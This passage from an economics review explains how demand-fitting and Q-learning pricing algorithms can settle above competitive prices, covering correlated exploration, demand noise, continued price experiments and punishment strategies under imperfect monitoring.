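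The proof has to show that the sellers keep moving together, because a correlation that arose only from their first moves might fade. In the upper cone, every seller starts by charging less than its own past average. For one seller to be the first to rise above its average, its price would first have to equal that average. An observation at the average price does not change the seller's average price or its fitted slope, so only the intercept can change. The rivals are still charging less than their own past averages, which reduces the seller's sales and lowers the intercept. The seller's price therefore falls, when crossing would require it to rise. No seller can cross first, so all of them stay below their averages. The same argument shows that in the lower cone they all stay above their averages.

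The sellers' prices are always on the same side of their averages, so each new period adds to the covariance of their prices. Positive covariance makes each seller charge more than the best reply to its rivals' average price. Long-run prices therefore can't be below the Nash price, because the lowest-priced seller's best reply would be above its current price, and its biased demand line would lead it to charge even more. Baek and colleagues then show that prices can't converge to exactly the Nash price from the lower cone, because the covariance built up on the way would still push them higher.

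If two sellers draw their average exploration prices uniformly from a band that includes the Nash price, the chance that these averages land in one of the cones is at least (2 − c/b)/4, or 40% in the example. With ten sellers, if two set the limits of a narrower band and the other eight draw their averages within it, the chance is at least 44%. If all ten drew independently from the full range, the chance would be much smaller because they would rarely start close enough together.

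Starting outside the cones can lead to prices below the Nash price. If one seller explores around 1.2 and its rival explores around 2.0, the first raises its price as the rival cuts its own. Their prices are then negatively correlated, which makes the fitted lines too steep. For two sellers, Baek and colleagues prove that prices still settle inside one of the cones or on its edge. If the sellers later explore again around prices strictly inside a cone, the theorem applies and the next round ends above the Nash price.

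### How far above the Nash price

Baek and colleagues work out how high prices go when all sellers explore around the same average price with the same small amount of variation. The theorem about cones does not give this price level.

| Average exploration price | Long-run price | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below Nash | Joint-monopoly price | 1.2 leads to 2.083 |
| Between Nash and monopoly | Stays where it is | 1.8 leads to 1.8 |
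| Above monopoly | Joint-monopoly price | 2.3 leads to 2.083 |

Exploring at low prices can thus lead to higher final prices than exploring at moderately high ones, because prices stop moving once the correlation r reaches the level at which the sellers' current average is a resting price. For an average of 1.8, that level is 0.53. The sellers first cut their prices to 1.61, and this joint cut starts to create correlation. As r increases, their prices climb back towards the average. If the exploration prices varied little, a small joint movement is enough to bring r to 0.53, so the sellers stop close to where they began.

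Sellers who start at an average price of 1.2 have no such stopping point nearby, because prices below the Nash level can persist only if r is negative, and prices that always move together cannot produce a negative r. The sellers keep raising their prices, and the joint movement becomes so large compared with the original independent variation that r approaches 1. Sellers who start at 2.3 must cut their prices, because even perfect correlation cannot support a price above the monopoly level. They first drop to 1.71, below the monopoly price, and then return to it as the large joint cut pushes r towards 1.

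The result holds exactly only in a limit whose steps are taken in order. First the exploration phase becomes long enough for random errors to vanish, then the exploitation phase becomes infinitely longer than the exploration phase, and finally the variation in exploration prices shrinks to zero. If the variation shrank first, the sellers would have no information about the slope, and demand noise would determine their prices. If the highest allowed price is below the monopoly price, it replaces the monopoly price in the result.

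But the variation does not have to be tiny. The proof bounds how far the final price can be from the average exploration price. If sellers explore prices around an average of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the final price is between about 1.75 and 1.80. With the same standard deviation around an average of 1.2, the final price is at least 2.08.

In numerical solutions for two sellers, Baek and colleagues found that prices were lower, and closer to the Nash level, when the sellers' exploration prices were more spread out, because independent variation dilutes the correlation that builds up later. Random exploration therefore lowers prices here, as it does for epsilon-greedy bandits, while random demand has no effect in the limit.

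They also solved the equations for ten sellers whose average exploration prices lay in a common band. Averaged over the bands they tried, the final price was 0.758, roughly a quarter of the way from the Nash price of 0.667 to the monopoly price of 1. It was above Nash in 79% of the bands, and the lowest final price was 0.652, only slightly below Nash. Sellers thus need fairly similar starting points to reach prices near the monopoly level, but not to reach prices somewhat above Nash.

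### Simulations with demand noise

Real sellers have limited data, so Baek and colleagues also simulated the process with random demand shocks. They used two sellers with a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, which again gives a Nash price of 0.667 and a monopoly price of 1. The demand shocks had a standard deviation of 0.05, or 7.5% of sales at the Nash price. The exploration prices also had a standard deviation of 0.05. They ran 2,500 simulations for each pair of average exploration prices between 0.5 and 0.85.

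With 10 periods of exploration and 50 of exploitation, average final prices followed the fluid limit only roughly, and the boundaries between high and low outcomes were blurred. With 100 periods of exploration and 500 of exploitation, the match was visibly closer. This is expected from the formula for the slope error, which gives a typical error of about 0.32 after 10 periods of exploration and 0.10 after 100 in this market, where the true slope is −1.

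Average prices can hide large differences between runs. In a longer simulation, with 100 periods of exploration and 9,900 of exploitation, both sellers explored around 0.66, just below the Nash price. About three quarters of the runs ended near the monopoly price, as the fluid limit predicts, but the rest stayed near the Nash price. A slope error of 0.10 moves the first fitted price by 0.03 or 0.04, several times the distance between 0.66 and the Nash price, so the two sellers could easily start by moving in opposite directions. When they explored around 0.75 and 0.85, the final prices clustered around a single value. Noise of this size therefore affects the outcome mainly when the sellers start close to the Nash price.

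These simulations do not test strong noise. A sales shock of 0.05, multiplied by the price, changes profit by 0.033 at the Nash price and 0.05 at the monopoly price, which is 0.6 to 0.9 times the difference in profit between the two prices. The corresponding ratio was 1.2 in the least noisy market that Hansen and colleagues simulated and 120 in the noisiest. The evidence that high prices persist under much stronger noise comes from the theorem, which requires exploration to grow with the square of the noise. If shocks were ten times larger, sellers would need 100 times as many exploration periods to estimate the slope equally well.

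With less data than that, noise would affect prices, but it might not lower them. A fitted line that is too flat raises the price by more than a line that is too steep by the same amount lowers it. For sellers who explored around 1.2 in the earlier example, the correct slope gives a first price of 1.49, while a slope of −0.5 would give 2.38 and a slope of −1.5 would give 1.19. Symmetric errors in the slope therefore raise the first price on average. They also make the sellers' prices differ, which weakens the correlation, and the simulations do not show which effect is larger.

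Wu and Zeevi prove that the effect of noise on the estimated slope disappears over time only if the seller's own price keeps varying enough. The sum of squared deviations from the seller's average price must grow slightly faster than the logarithm of time. If the price settles too quickly, later sales add almost no information about the slope, and the error from early shocks becomes permanent. This error is negligible in the fluid limit because the exploration phase is so long. After a short exploration phase, two otherwise identical markets could settle at different prices because of shocks in their first few periods.

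### Why noise affects UCB sellers differently

Independent shocks lower UCB sellers' prices because they stop the sellers from making the same choices in the same periods. Sellers who fit demand curves do not need to match period by period, because their correlation comes from a large shared price movement, such as the rise from 1.2 to 2.0 in the example. Both sellers raise their prices because both started below their best replies, so the rise does not depend on their receiving the same shocks. A shock that leads one of them to charge 1.85 when the other charges 1.90 hardly changes the correlation, since both prices are still far above their averages.

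Line-fitting sellers also need less correlation than bandits do to keep prices above the competitive level. If noise reduced r from 0.9 to 0.5, bandits in the two-price example would turn towards the low price, but line-fitting sellers in the market with a Nash price of 1.5625 would still have a resting price of about 1.79.

Once their prices have settled, line-fitting sellers also stop producing the data that could correct their estimates. A seller could learn how sensitive its customers are to price by changing its own price while its rival's stays fixed, but the routine gives it no reason to do so. Demand shocks do not provide this information, because they change sales without changing prices. Independent price changes do, and two papers, one by Light and Wang and the other by Wu and Zeevi, prove that prices can return to the Nash level if sellers keep making such changes.

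## Continued price experiments and the return to the Nash price

Wu and Zeevi study oblivious sellers who keep experimenting with prices after fitting a demand curve. In every period, each seller follows the estimate-then-optimize routine but adds a random perturbation to the price before posting it. The perturbations average zero and are independent across sellers and periods. Demand shocks are also independent, average zero and stay within fixed limits. Whether prices return to the Nash level depends mainly on how fast the sellers shrink their perturbations.

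### Two errors in the fitted slope

With two sellers, the slope that a seller fits is

fitted slope = −b + cr + w

As before, cr is the error from leaving out the rival's price. The term w, which Wu and Zeevi call self-noise, comes from demand shocks that happened to coincide with high or low prices:

w = Σ(p − p̄)ε / J, where J = Σ(p − p̄)²

Here ε is the demand shock in a period, p̄ is the seller's average price, and both sums run over all past periods. J, the cumulative price variance, measures how much the seller has varied its own price so far.

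The typical size of this error is the standard deviation of the shocks divided by √J, as it is after a single exploration phase. Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the perturbations are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Each period then adds about 0.0033 to J, and after 1,000 periods w is typically 0.055. In the market with a Nash price of 1.5625, an error of that size moves the next price by 0.04 or 0.05. After 100,000 periods, w is typically ten times smaller.

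More price variation always helps against w. It reduces r only if the rival's price does not move along with the seller's.

### How much variation cancels the noise

Wu and Zeevi prove that w vanishes if J grows faster than ln n × ln ln n, where n is the number of periods. This threshold for exploration rises slowly, from about 20 after 10,000 periods to about 36 after a million. Only the growth rate matters, so J can be well below these values as long as it grows faster than the threshold in the long run.

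The logarithms enter because the seller has to estimate its average demand as well as the slope. After m periods, chance can shift average sales by an amount of order √(ln ln m / m). The squares of these errors sum to roughly ln n × ln ln n over n periods, and J has to grow faster than that sum.

A seller can exceed the floor even with perturbations that become very small. If their variance shrinks in proportion to n^(−η), J grows at least like n^(1−η), which is enough for any η below 1. Keskin and Zeevi showed in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (2014) that a seller without rivals best balances learning and earning when J grows like √n, or η = 0.5. This is far above the floor, so sellers who follow the standard advice for a monopolist have no lasting problem with demand noise, though they can still have one with r.

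### Why shrinking perturbations leave many possible prices

Wu and Zeevi ran two sellers with η = 0.5 in the market with a Nash price of 1.5625 and a joint-monopoly price of 2.083. Prices could range from 0.5 to 2.5. The variance of the perturbations was 0.025/√(n + 1), so a typical perturbation shrank from 0.13 to 0.016 over 10,000 periods. Of three runs with these settings, one ended near the Nash price, one near the joint-monopoly price and one near neither.

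Their theorem explains part of this. If J is above the floor but grows more slowly than n by a factor of slightly more than (ln n)², each seller's average price converges, but the limit can differ from run to run. If the correlations also converge, the limits satisfy the resting-price equations of Cooper and colleagues. With two sellers, there are two equations in four unknowns (the two prices and the two values of r), so many pairs of prices can satisfy them.

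Independent perturbations dilute existing correlation, but the sellers' response creates new correlation. For a rough calculation without demand noise, suppose two identical sellers have both charged 1.8 on average and r is 0.53, the value that holds prices there. If perturbations lower r to 0.45, each seller fits a steeper line and its best price falls to about 1.77. Both sellers now charge less than their past average in the same periods, which raises r. When the perturbations have a standard deviation of about 0.04, the dilution and the shared cuts nearly balance, but r stays a little too low to hold the price still.

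If the perturbations stay the same size, the current price remains about 0.03 below the average. The average then falls by roughly 0.07 each time the price history becomes ten times longer, until it reaches the Nash price. If the variance of the perturbations shrinks as 1/√n, the gap between the current price and the average also closes. Each tenfold increase in the length of the history then lowers the average by less than the one before, and the average settles near 1.7.

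Identical sellers usually finish above the Nash price because shared price movements only raise r. Wu and Zeevi's larger simulation ran for 80,000 periods from widely spread starting prices, with a perturbation variance of 0.3(n + 1)^(−0.85) for each seller. The two sellers' average prices were close to each other and, in most runs, lay between the Nash and joint-monopoly prices.

### When one seller experiments more

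When the schedules differed, with an exponent of 0.2 for one seller and 0.9 for the other, prices instead clustered around the Nash price, and near-monopoly outcomes disappeared. Wu and Zeevi found the same contrast with epsilon-greedy exploration and with ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the estimates slightly.

The explanation is an inequality. If J is a seller's cumulative price variance and J′ its rival's, then

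|r| ≤ √(J′/J)

so a seller whose price varies much more than its rival's has an r close to zero. In the unequal simulation, the perturbations alone add up to about 3,100 for one seller and 6 for the other. If they accounted for all the price variation, r could be at most 0.044 for the seller that experiments more, and the rival would distort its slope by less than 0.02. That seller therefore charges close to the best reply. In this market the best reply rises by only a fifth of any increase in the rival's price, so if the rival settles anywhere between 1.2 and 2.0, the best reply is between 1.49 and 1.65.

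For the seller that experiments less, the same inequality allows r to be as high as 23, so it effectively doesn't restrict r. The rival's perturbations also act like extra demand noise in this seller's data, because each one changes this seller's sales by 0.4 times the perturbation, so its prices varied a good deal between runs.

Wu and Zeevi call this variance dominance and state the result in terms of regret, measured against the best reply to the rival's actual price in every period. This benchmark is more demanding than the best fixed price. If J grows faster for one dominant seller than for every rival, again by a logarithmic margin, the dominant seller's average regret per period shrinks to zero. The average regret of a seller with less variation shrinks to zero only if the rivals' effect on its slope averages to zero in the long run, which Wu and Zeevi argue would be a coincidence.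 In their simulations of 200,000 periods, the dominant seller used an exponent of 0.3 and its rival used 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The rival's total regret grew in proportion to time in all three cases.

Wu and Zeevi conclude that high prices are brittle because they depend on equal exploration schedules, which are unlikely without explicit coordination. But two sellers who buy the same pricing software and keep its default settings would have equal schedules without coordinating. Where the schedules differ in the price simulations, they differ greatly, and Wu and Zeevi do not report prices for smaller differences, such as two sellers with the same exponent and different starting variances.

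### The pressure to keep experimenting

A seller can avoid being less informed than its rival by experimenting more, and the rival can do the same. Wu and Zeevi argue that this "spiral-up" ends with perturbations that never shrink. J then grows in proportion to n, the fastest rate possible when prices are bounded.

The argument is weaker than the theorems around it, because a seller with lower regret does not always earn more. In the earlier market with a Nash price of 1.5625, if r is zero for the seller that experiments more and 0.3 for its rival, their prices settle at 1.58 and 1.67. The rival earns 2.444 per period, which is 0.01 less than its best reply would earn but slightly more than the Nash profit of 2.441. The other seller earns 2.507. If the rival experimented just as persistently, prices would fall to the Nash level and both would earn less. Wu and Zeevi leave to future work a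 model in which sellers choose how to explore. In Conjeaud's model of Q-learning sellers, firms that made this choice kept profits above the competitive level.

But if all sellers keep experimenting, only the Nash price can last. Once the fitted prices stop moving, the only variation in new data comes from the perturbations. These are independent, so r tends to zero and the fitted slope becomes correct. Epsilon-greedy bandits that never stop experimenting return to the low price for a similar reason.

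Wu and Zeevi prove that in the averaged version of the process, prices that start near the Nash price always converge to it. Their proof of convergence from any starting point requires exploration to be strong compared with the effect of the omitted prices. They also simulated 18 markets with 3, 5 or 10 sellers for 10,000 periods. The condition failed by a factor of 10 to 100 in every market, yet the squared distance from the Nash prices still fell in proportion to 1/n.

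The price perturbations in these simulations were large. The smallest had a variance of 0.05, which is a standard deviation of 0.22, or about 14% of a price of 1.5625. Smaller perturbations should also bring prices down, but the rough calculation above suggests that they can take a very long time. At an average price of 1.8, perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.1 lower the average by about 0.14 for each tenfold increase in the length of the price history, and perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.04 lower it by about half as much.

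Larger price perturbations speed up learning but reduce profit more. Each seller loses b times the variance of its perturbations in every period, because profit falls on both sides of the best price. A variance of 0.05 costs 2% of the Nash profit in this market, and the uniform perturbations of up to 0.1 cost about 0.14%. Since prices return to the Nash level, nothing offsets this loss, and the profit gain index ends up slightly below zero. Given this result, Wu and Zeevi prefer to call high prices among oblivious sellers "failures to learn" instead of collusion.

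### Including rivals' prices in the model

An informed seller avoids the problem by adding rivals' prices to its regression. It can then separate the effect of its own price from the effect of theirs, unless the prices are perfectly correlated. To choose its next price, it must also forecast rivals' prices. Wu and Zeevi use each rival's average past price as the forecast.

If all sellers are informed, prices converge to the Nash level even though the perturbations shrink, so the profit lost to experimenting disappears over time. In mixed markets, prices also converge to the Nash level, but under stricter conditions, and only the oblivious sellers keep losing profit to experiments. The table shows average profits over 200 runs of 60,000 periods in a market with a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.6, where each seller earns 3.19 at the Nash price of 1.79 and 3.91 at the joint-monopoly price.

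| First seller | Second seller | Variance of oblivious sellers' perturbations | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Oblivious | 0.20 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Oblivious | Oblivious | 0.05 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Oblivious | Informed | 0.10 | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Oblivious | Informed, with perfect forecasts | 0.10 | 3.14 | 3.41 |
| Informed | Informed | None | 3.19 | 3.19 |

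Wu and Zeevi treat the choice of model as a game. Whatever the rival does, a seller that switches from oblivious to informed raises its long-run profit to at least the Nash level, so being informed is the dominant strategy. In the only equilibrium, every seller is informed and prices are competitive.

This conclusion depends on what oblivious sellers would otherwise earn. In the game, they earn the profits from constant experiments, which are below the Nash profit by construction. Two oblivious sellers whose experiments shrink on the same schedule would usually end above the Nash price and could earn more than 3.19 each. The theorem for mixed markets doesn't cover an informed seller facing a rival with shrinking experiments, so it is unclear whether either seller would gain by switching. The game also assumes that sellers can observe rivals' prices for free.

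The row with perfect forecasts is an exception to the return to Nash prices. There, the informed seller knows its rival's next price, including the perturbation, and charges the best reply to it. In this market the best reply moves by 0.3 for every unit the rival's price moves, so whenever the oblivious seller experiments, the informed seller's price changes too. The oblivious seller's r stays at 0.3 however long it experiments, and it fits a slope of −0.82 instead of −1. Prices settle at about 1.98 and 1.84, both above the Nash price of 1.79. Wu and Zeevi present this as an upper limit on what better forecasts could earn, because a seller cannot see a random perturbation in advance. But software that reacts to a rival's posted price within the same sales period could come close to that limit.

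### Correlated experiments and conjectural variations

Light and Wang allow the sellers' experiments to be related from the start. Each seller varies its price around a focal price for a batch of periods. It then fits a demand line to that batch alone and moves its focal price part of the way towards the price that this line implies is best. Over successive batches, the experiments shrink and the batches lengthen. For the error from demand noise to vanish, batches must become more than four times as long each time the experiments halve in size. Demand shocks must be independent over time and independent of the experiments, but they can affect several sellers at once.

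Prices converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium, in which each seller charges the best price given its belief about how its rival's price would respond to a change in its own. With linear demand, two sellers who each expect the other to match a fraction A of any price change reach the resting price given earlier, with A in place of r. The idea dates from the 1920s, and economists have long criticised it because the beliefs need not reflect how rivals behave. The sellers in Light and Wang's model hold no such beliefs. If neither seller observes the other's price, A is instead the covariance of the two sellers' price experiments divided by the variance of the seller's own.

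Suppose each seller runs a switchback experiment, in which it charges its normal price in some periods and a slightly higher test price in others. Then A is the probability that the rival charges its test price when the seller does, minus the probability that it does so when the seller doesn't. Suppose also that both sellers use the same repricing software, which is active half of the time. Each seller charges the test price with probability 80% when the software is active and 20% when it is inactive, so each tests half of the time. The rival tests in 68% of the periods in which the seller tests and in 32% of the others, so A is 0.36. The table gives the resulting prices in the market with a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.4.

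| Timing of the two sellers' tests | A | Resting price | Profit gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.563 | 0 |
| Shared software, as described | 0.36 | 1.717 | 0.51 |
| Always in the same periods | 1 | 2.083 | 1 |
| Always in opposite periods | −1 | 1.250 | −1.56 |

In all four rows the sellers experiment indefinitely, and demand noise does not affect the resulting prices. Independent experiments bring prices to the Nash level, while moderately correlated ones give the sellers half of the possible gain from joint monopoly. Light and Wang mention several reasons why experiments might coincide in practice, including repricing tools that reset prices overnight, platform limits on how often software can update prices, and sales events that affect many sellers at once. Shared demand shifts can also make experiments coincide if they prompt several pricing systems to start exploring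 again, so demand shocks can still affect prices through the timing of experiments.

The proof requires that the price that looks best to a seller not react too strongly to current prices. For two identical sellers with linear demand and an A of zero or more, the condition is (1 + 3A)c < 2b. It holds for the first three rows of the table, and a related formula covers the fourth. In Hansen and colleagues' market, where c is two thirds of b, the condition holds only when A is below 0.67. If the condition fails, each seller still tends to move its price in the direction that would raise its profit if its conjecture were true, but the prices may not settle. With logit demand, equal price sensitivities and independent experiments, market shares below 60% are enough to meet the proof's requirement.

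Prices converge slowly. The average squared distance from the resting price falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of periods, so halving the typical distance takes about 16 times as many periods.

Observing some rivals' prices does not always bring prices closer to the Nash level. Light and Wang construct a market in which small sellers track one large seller but not each other. Suppose each small seller's price experiments have a correlation of 0.8 with the large seller's and 0.5 with the other small seller's, and all experiments have the same variance. Once a small seller includes the large seller's price in its regression, the part of its own experiments that this price does not explain is negatively correlated with the other small seller's experiments, and A is about −0.39. The small sellers then overestimate how sensitive their customers are to price and charge less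 than they otherwise would. Adding the last missing price to every regression brings all prices back to the Nash level.

Two closely related papers study other sources of correlation. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Lin and Sarıtaç, 2025) considers two sellers who fit demand lines without the rival's price. According to Wu and Zeevi, it derives a stability condition under which prices converge to the Nash equilibrium. Light and Wang add that it identifies correlated exploration as one cause of higher prices. *Driven to Collusion* (Yang, Gao and Wang, 2026) focuses on price imitation. Wu and Zeevi report that the oblivious sellers in this paper reach the Nash equilibrium when they observe only some of the prices, whereas Light and Wang report that imitation can push prices towards the collusive level. Imitation would be hard to counter with more experiments. If a rival copies 30% of every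 price change in the same period, it also copies 30% of every experiment, so r cannot fall to zero.

### Why a single exploration phase ends differently

Baek and colleagues' sellers also explored independently, but their prices often ended well above the Nash level. The difference is that these sellers stopped exploring, and the shared price movements that followed stayed in their data.

In the earlier example of sellers who explored around 1.2, the 100 exploration periods contribute about 0.25 to each seller's J, and the ten periods of shared price increases that follow contribute about 4. Perturbations of the original size would need 1,600 periods to add as much independent variation as the shared increases added shared variation, and the sellers would keep moving their prices together during that time.

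Whether sellers keep old data also matters. Light and Wang's sellers reach the Nash price with independent experiments that shrink towards zero, although shrinking experiments left Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers with many possible prices. Light and Wang's sellers keep their focal prices fixed within each batch of data and discard the batch after using it. When both sellers raise their focal prices together, the increase happens between batches, so no regression includes it. The experiments therefore make up all the price variation that a seller uses, even when they are very small. Wu and Zeevi's sellers keep their whole history, so their experiments have to outweigh every shared price movement since the first period.

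## Q-learning with memory: punishment strategies under demand shocks

Oblivious sellers reach high prices because they misjudge demand, and enough independent experimentation corrects the mistake. Q-learning sellers that remember past prices can keep prices high without misjudging demand. Each may learn to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Demand noise threatens this strategy because a seller can mistake weak demand for the effect of a rival's price cut.

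### How memory makes punishment possible

A Q-learning algorithm's table holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of every action a in every situation s that it can remember. Profit one period ahead counts for a fraction δ of its value, profit two periods ahead for δ², and so on, where δ is the discount factor. After each period, the algorithm updates a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

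In their study of imperfect monitoring, Calvano and colleagues set the learning rate, α, to 0.15 and δ to 0.95.

In the two-price example, suppose the rival charges 0.8 only if both sellers charged 0.8 in the previous period. Charging 0.8 forever is worth 0.192/(1 − 0.95), or 3.84. A seller that has never seen the rival's response might expect to undercut once and then carry on as before, which would be worth 0.24 + 0.95 × 3.84 = 3.888. It tries 0.4. The rival switches to the low price, and from then on both sellers earn 0.144 per period, which is worth 2.88. If the seller already knows the value of that situation, its estimate for undercutting falls to

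0.85 × 3.888 + 0.15 × (0.24 + 0.95 × 2.88) = 3.75

After one trial, undercutting looks worse than keeping the high price.

The seller learns to avoid the cut because its price today affects its rival's price tomorrow, and the discounted term in the update rule includes the effect on later profits. The rule contains no separate instruction to punish or to avoid punishment. If δ were zero, the seller would count only the 0.24 and always undercut. In this example, even a permanent price war deters undercutting only if δ is above 0.5.

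### Price wars that start by accident

The rival in this example sees the price cut. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that cannot see what their rivals do. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and total sales and demand determine a single market price. A low price may mean that a rival sold more than its share or that demand was weak.

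In Green and Porter's model, firms restrict their output as long as the price stays above a threshold. When the price falls below it, they start a price war, raising output for several periods before returning to the restricted level. If the strategy works, nobody cheats and weak demand causes every price war. The firms must still respond to low prices this way, because otherwise a firm could sell more and pass off the lower price as the result of weak demand.

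Calvano and colleagues adapted this model for two Q-learning firms. Production costs nothing, and the price in each period is

price = d − (first firm's output + second firm's output)

Demand, d, is 290 or 310 with equal probability, independently of earlier periods, and the firms choose their outputs before they learn its value. At the Nash outcome each firm sells 100 units and earns 10,000 on average, compared with 75 units and 11,250 at the joint-monopoly outcome. The firms therefore collude by selling less, which raises the price.

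If both firms sell 75 units, the price is 160 when demand is strong and 140 when it is weak. If one firm raises its output to 95, its average profit rises to 12,350, and the price is 140 when demand is strong and 120 when it is weak. A price of 120 therefore occurs only if a firm has cheated, but a price of 140 could mean either cheating under strong demand or no cheating under weak demand.

With only two levels of demand, sophisticated firms could avoid accidental price wars. They could ignore prices of 140 and 160, and respond to any other price by selling 100 units each for two periods. A firm that cheated by selling 95 units would go undetected half of the time, but its expected loss from the war would still be about 1,160 with δ at 0.95, slightly more than its gain of 1,100. If shocks could take any size, firms could not be sure of cheating from any price, and would have to risk accidental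 wars. The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated is therefore more favourable to collusion than one with shocks of any size.

### Punishments that fade

Each firm in these simulations chose among 15 outputs, from 70 to 105 units in steps of 2.5. It remembered only the previous period's price, which could take 37 values, so its Q-table had 555 entries. The probability that a firm chose its output at random started at 100% and halved about every 173,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

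A firm with such a short memory cannot carry out Green and Porter's strategy, because it cannot count how long a price war has lasted. If it responds to low prices with high output, it keeps the price low and the war never ends.

The algorithms worked around this by scaling their response to the previous price. On average, a firm's output fell smoothly as that price rose, so firms produced more after a lower price. But the increase was small enough for the price to recover a little in the next period, which made the next increase smaller.

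A linear version shows the mechanism. With demand fixed at 300, suppose each firm normally sells 87.5 units at a price of 125 and adds 0.35 units for every unit the last price was below 125. Together the two firms add 0.7 units, so the price shortfall in each period is 70% of the one before. The table shows what happens when one firm sells ten extra units in one period.

| Period | Cheating firm's output | Other firm's output | Price | Cheating firm's profit |
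|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 87.5 | 87.5 | 125.0 | 10,938 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 115.0 | 11,213 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 118.0 | 10,738 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 120.1 | 10,803 |
| 4 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 121.6 | 10,846 |

The firm gains 275 in the first period. Its later losses, discounted at 0.95, add up to about 540, so the extra sales reduce its total profit. If each firm added more than 0.5 units for every unit of shortfall, the price would fall further each period instead of recovering.

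Calvano and colleagues tested the learned strategies by forcing one firm to expand its output for one period, then letting both firms follow their strategies again. On average, the other firm responded by selling more, and both gradually returned to their earlier outputs. The response was milder when demand was strong, because weak demand could also have produced the lower price. It was harsher when demand was already weak and could not explain the price. Calvano and colleagues do not report how often the forced expansion was profitable, the direct test of whether the punishment deters cheating.

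A fall in demand also sets off a response, since the firms react only to the price. In the straight-line version, these responses reduce profits only slightly. Low prices lead both firms to sell too much, but unusually high prices lead them to sell less, and the two effects nearly cancel. With demand at 290 or 310, the variation in output lowers the profit gain index by only about 0.04.

### How much the shocks reduce profits

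Calvano and colleagues compared firms that see only the price with firms that see both outputs. They repeated the comparison with five equally likely demand levels, from 250 to 350. The table gives the average profit gain index.

| What the firms observe | Fixed demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Five levels from 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 84.16% | 79.72% | 84.42% |
| Price only | 89.60% | 76.25% | 71.93% |

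With fixed demand, firms that see only the price do better, even though they have no extra useful information. Calvano and colleagues suggest two reasons. A smaller table lets the firms try each entry more often, and simpler strategies may be easier to coordinate.

They compare the two falls in profit to separate the effect of hidden outputs from that of random demand. When demand changes from fixed to two levels, profit falls by 13.35 percentage points for firms that see only the price and by 4.44 points for firms that see both outputs. They attribute the difference, 8.91 points, to imperfect monitoring. This assumes that a smaller table would help equally with and without shocks. But shocks also enlarge the table of a firm that sees only the price, because they increase the number of possible prices from 29 to 37.

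For the larger shocks, the same calculation gives about 18 points, but the fixed-demand figures it starts from are doubtful. They are the same to two decimals as for the original 15 outputs, although the firms in these simulations could choose among 27, from 60 to 125. Calvano and colleagues also say that the wider choice led to an index of about 80%. Comparing the two kinds of firm under the same random demand is safer, and it puts the disadvantage of seeing only the price at 3.5 points with the small shocks and 12.5 points with the large ones.

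Larger shocks make cheating easier to hide. If a firm sells 25 extra units at the joint-monopoly outcome, the resulting price could also have occurred without cheating in four cases out of five. If firms start a price war only when the price proves that someone cheated, the war would have to last six periods to deter this cheating, compared with two in the earlier example.

With larger shocks, the firms learned to hardly respond to moderate falls in price and to raise output only after large ones. This is probably because reacting to every fall in price lowers the index much more when shocks are larger. In the straight-line version, if the firms kept the same response under the larger shocks, the variation in their output would reduce the index by about 0.48, compared with 0.04 with the smaller shocks.

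Even the larger shocks are moderate compared with those in other studies. At the joint-monopoly output, profit under these shocks has a standard deviation of about 2,650, roughly twice the 1,250 difference between the joint-monopoly and Nash profits. The corresponding ratio in Hansen and colleagues' simulations ranged from 1.2 to 120. The results therefore show that punishment strategies persist under shocks in the milder part of that range.

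The shocks also affect both firms equally, so both see the same low price and start the price war together. If each firm had its own demand shock and saw only its own sales, it could start a price war for reasons its rival couldn't see. The rival would then have to decide whether to treat the price cut as cheating. Calvano and colleagues leave firm-specific shocks to future work.

Several variations changed profits less than one might expect. With small shocks and price-only observation, the index was 72.7% with three firms and 66.6% with four. Letting firms remember two past prices made almost no difference, but letting them remember three lowered the index to 64.5%, probably because a larger table is harder to learn. When demand shocks persisted, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive periods, the index rose to 86.7%, possibly because demand then changes less often and the firms spend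 less time reacting.

### Shocks that sellers see in advance

A demand shock that sellers see before they set prices can make undercutting more tempting, although it cannot hide a price cut. In the earlier example, undercutting the joint-monopoly price gains a seller 0.036 in a slump and 0.100 in a boom. A permanent return to the Nash price would cost the seller 0.051 per period on average. This loss deters undercutting in a slump if δ is above 0.41, but in a boom only if δ is above 0.66.

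Less patient sellers can reduce the temptation to undercut each other by charging less than the joint-monopoly price in booms. If their products are nearly identical, the boom price may even have to be lower than the slump price, because a seller that undercuts its rival wins nearly all of the rival's customers, and there are more of them in a boom.

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated Q-learning sellers that get demand information from a common third party. At high discount factors, the sellers charged the same supra-competitive price in every state of demand and sustained it with collusive strategies. Patient sellers do not need a constant price to collude, since in theory they could sustain the joint-monopoly price in both slumps and booms. But a constant price reduces the gain from undercutting in a boom, which in the example would fall from 0.100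 to 0.004 if both sellers always charged 0.6.

Random demand therefore does not by itself prevent collusion, because a shock that every seller can observe leaves the threat of punishment intact.

### The dispute over punishment

Even without demand shocks, researchers disagree about whether punishment keeps Q-learning sellers' prices high. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price in their main study, the rival lowered its price too, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. They concluded that the sellers had learned collusive strategies in the strict sense.

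In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue that neither the high prices nor this response proves the point. They limited the main study's market to two prices, the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price, and kept demand fixed. Each seller remembers the last pair of prices. There are four possible pairs, so each seller has 16 possible strategies, and the researchers could check all 256 combinations of two strategies.

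Only three strategies form an equilibrium when both sellers use them, meaning that neither seller can do better by changing its own strategy alone:

- always charging the low price;
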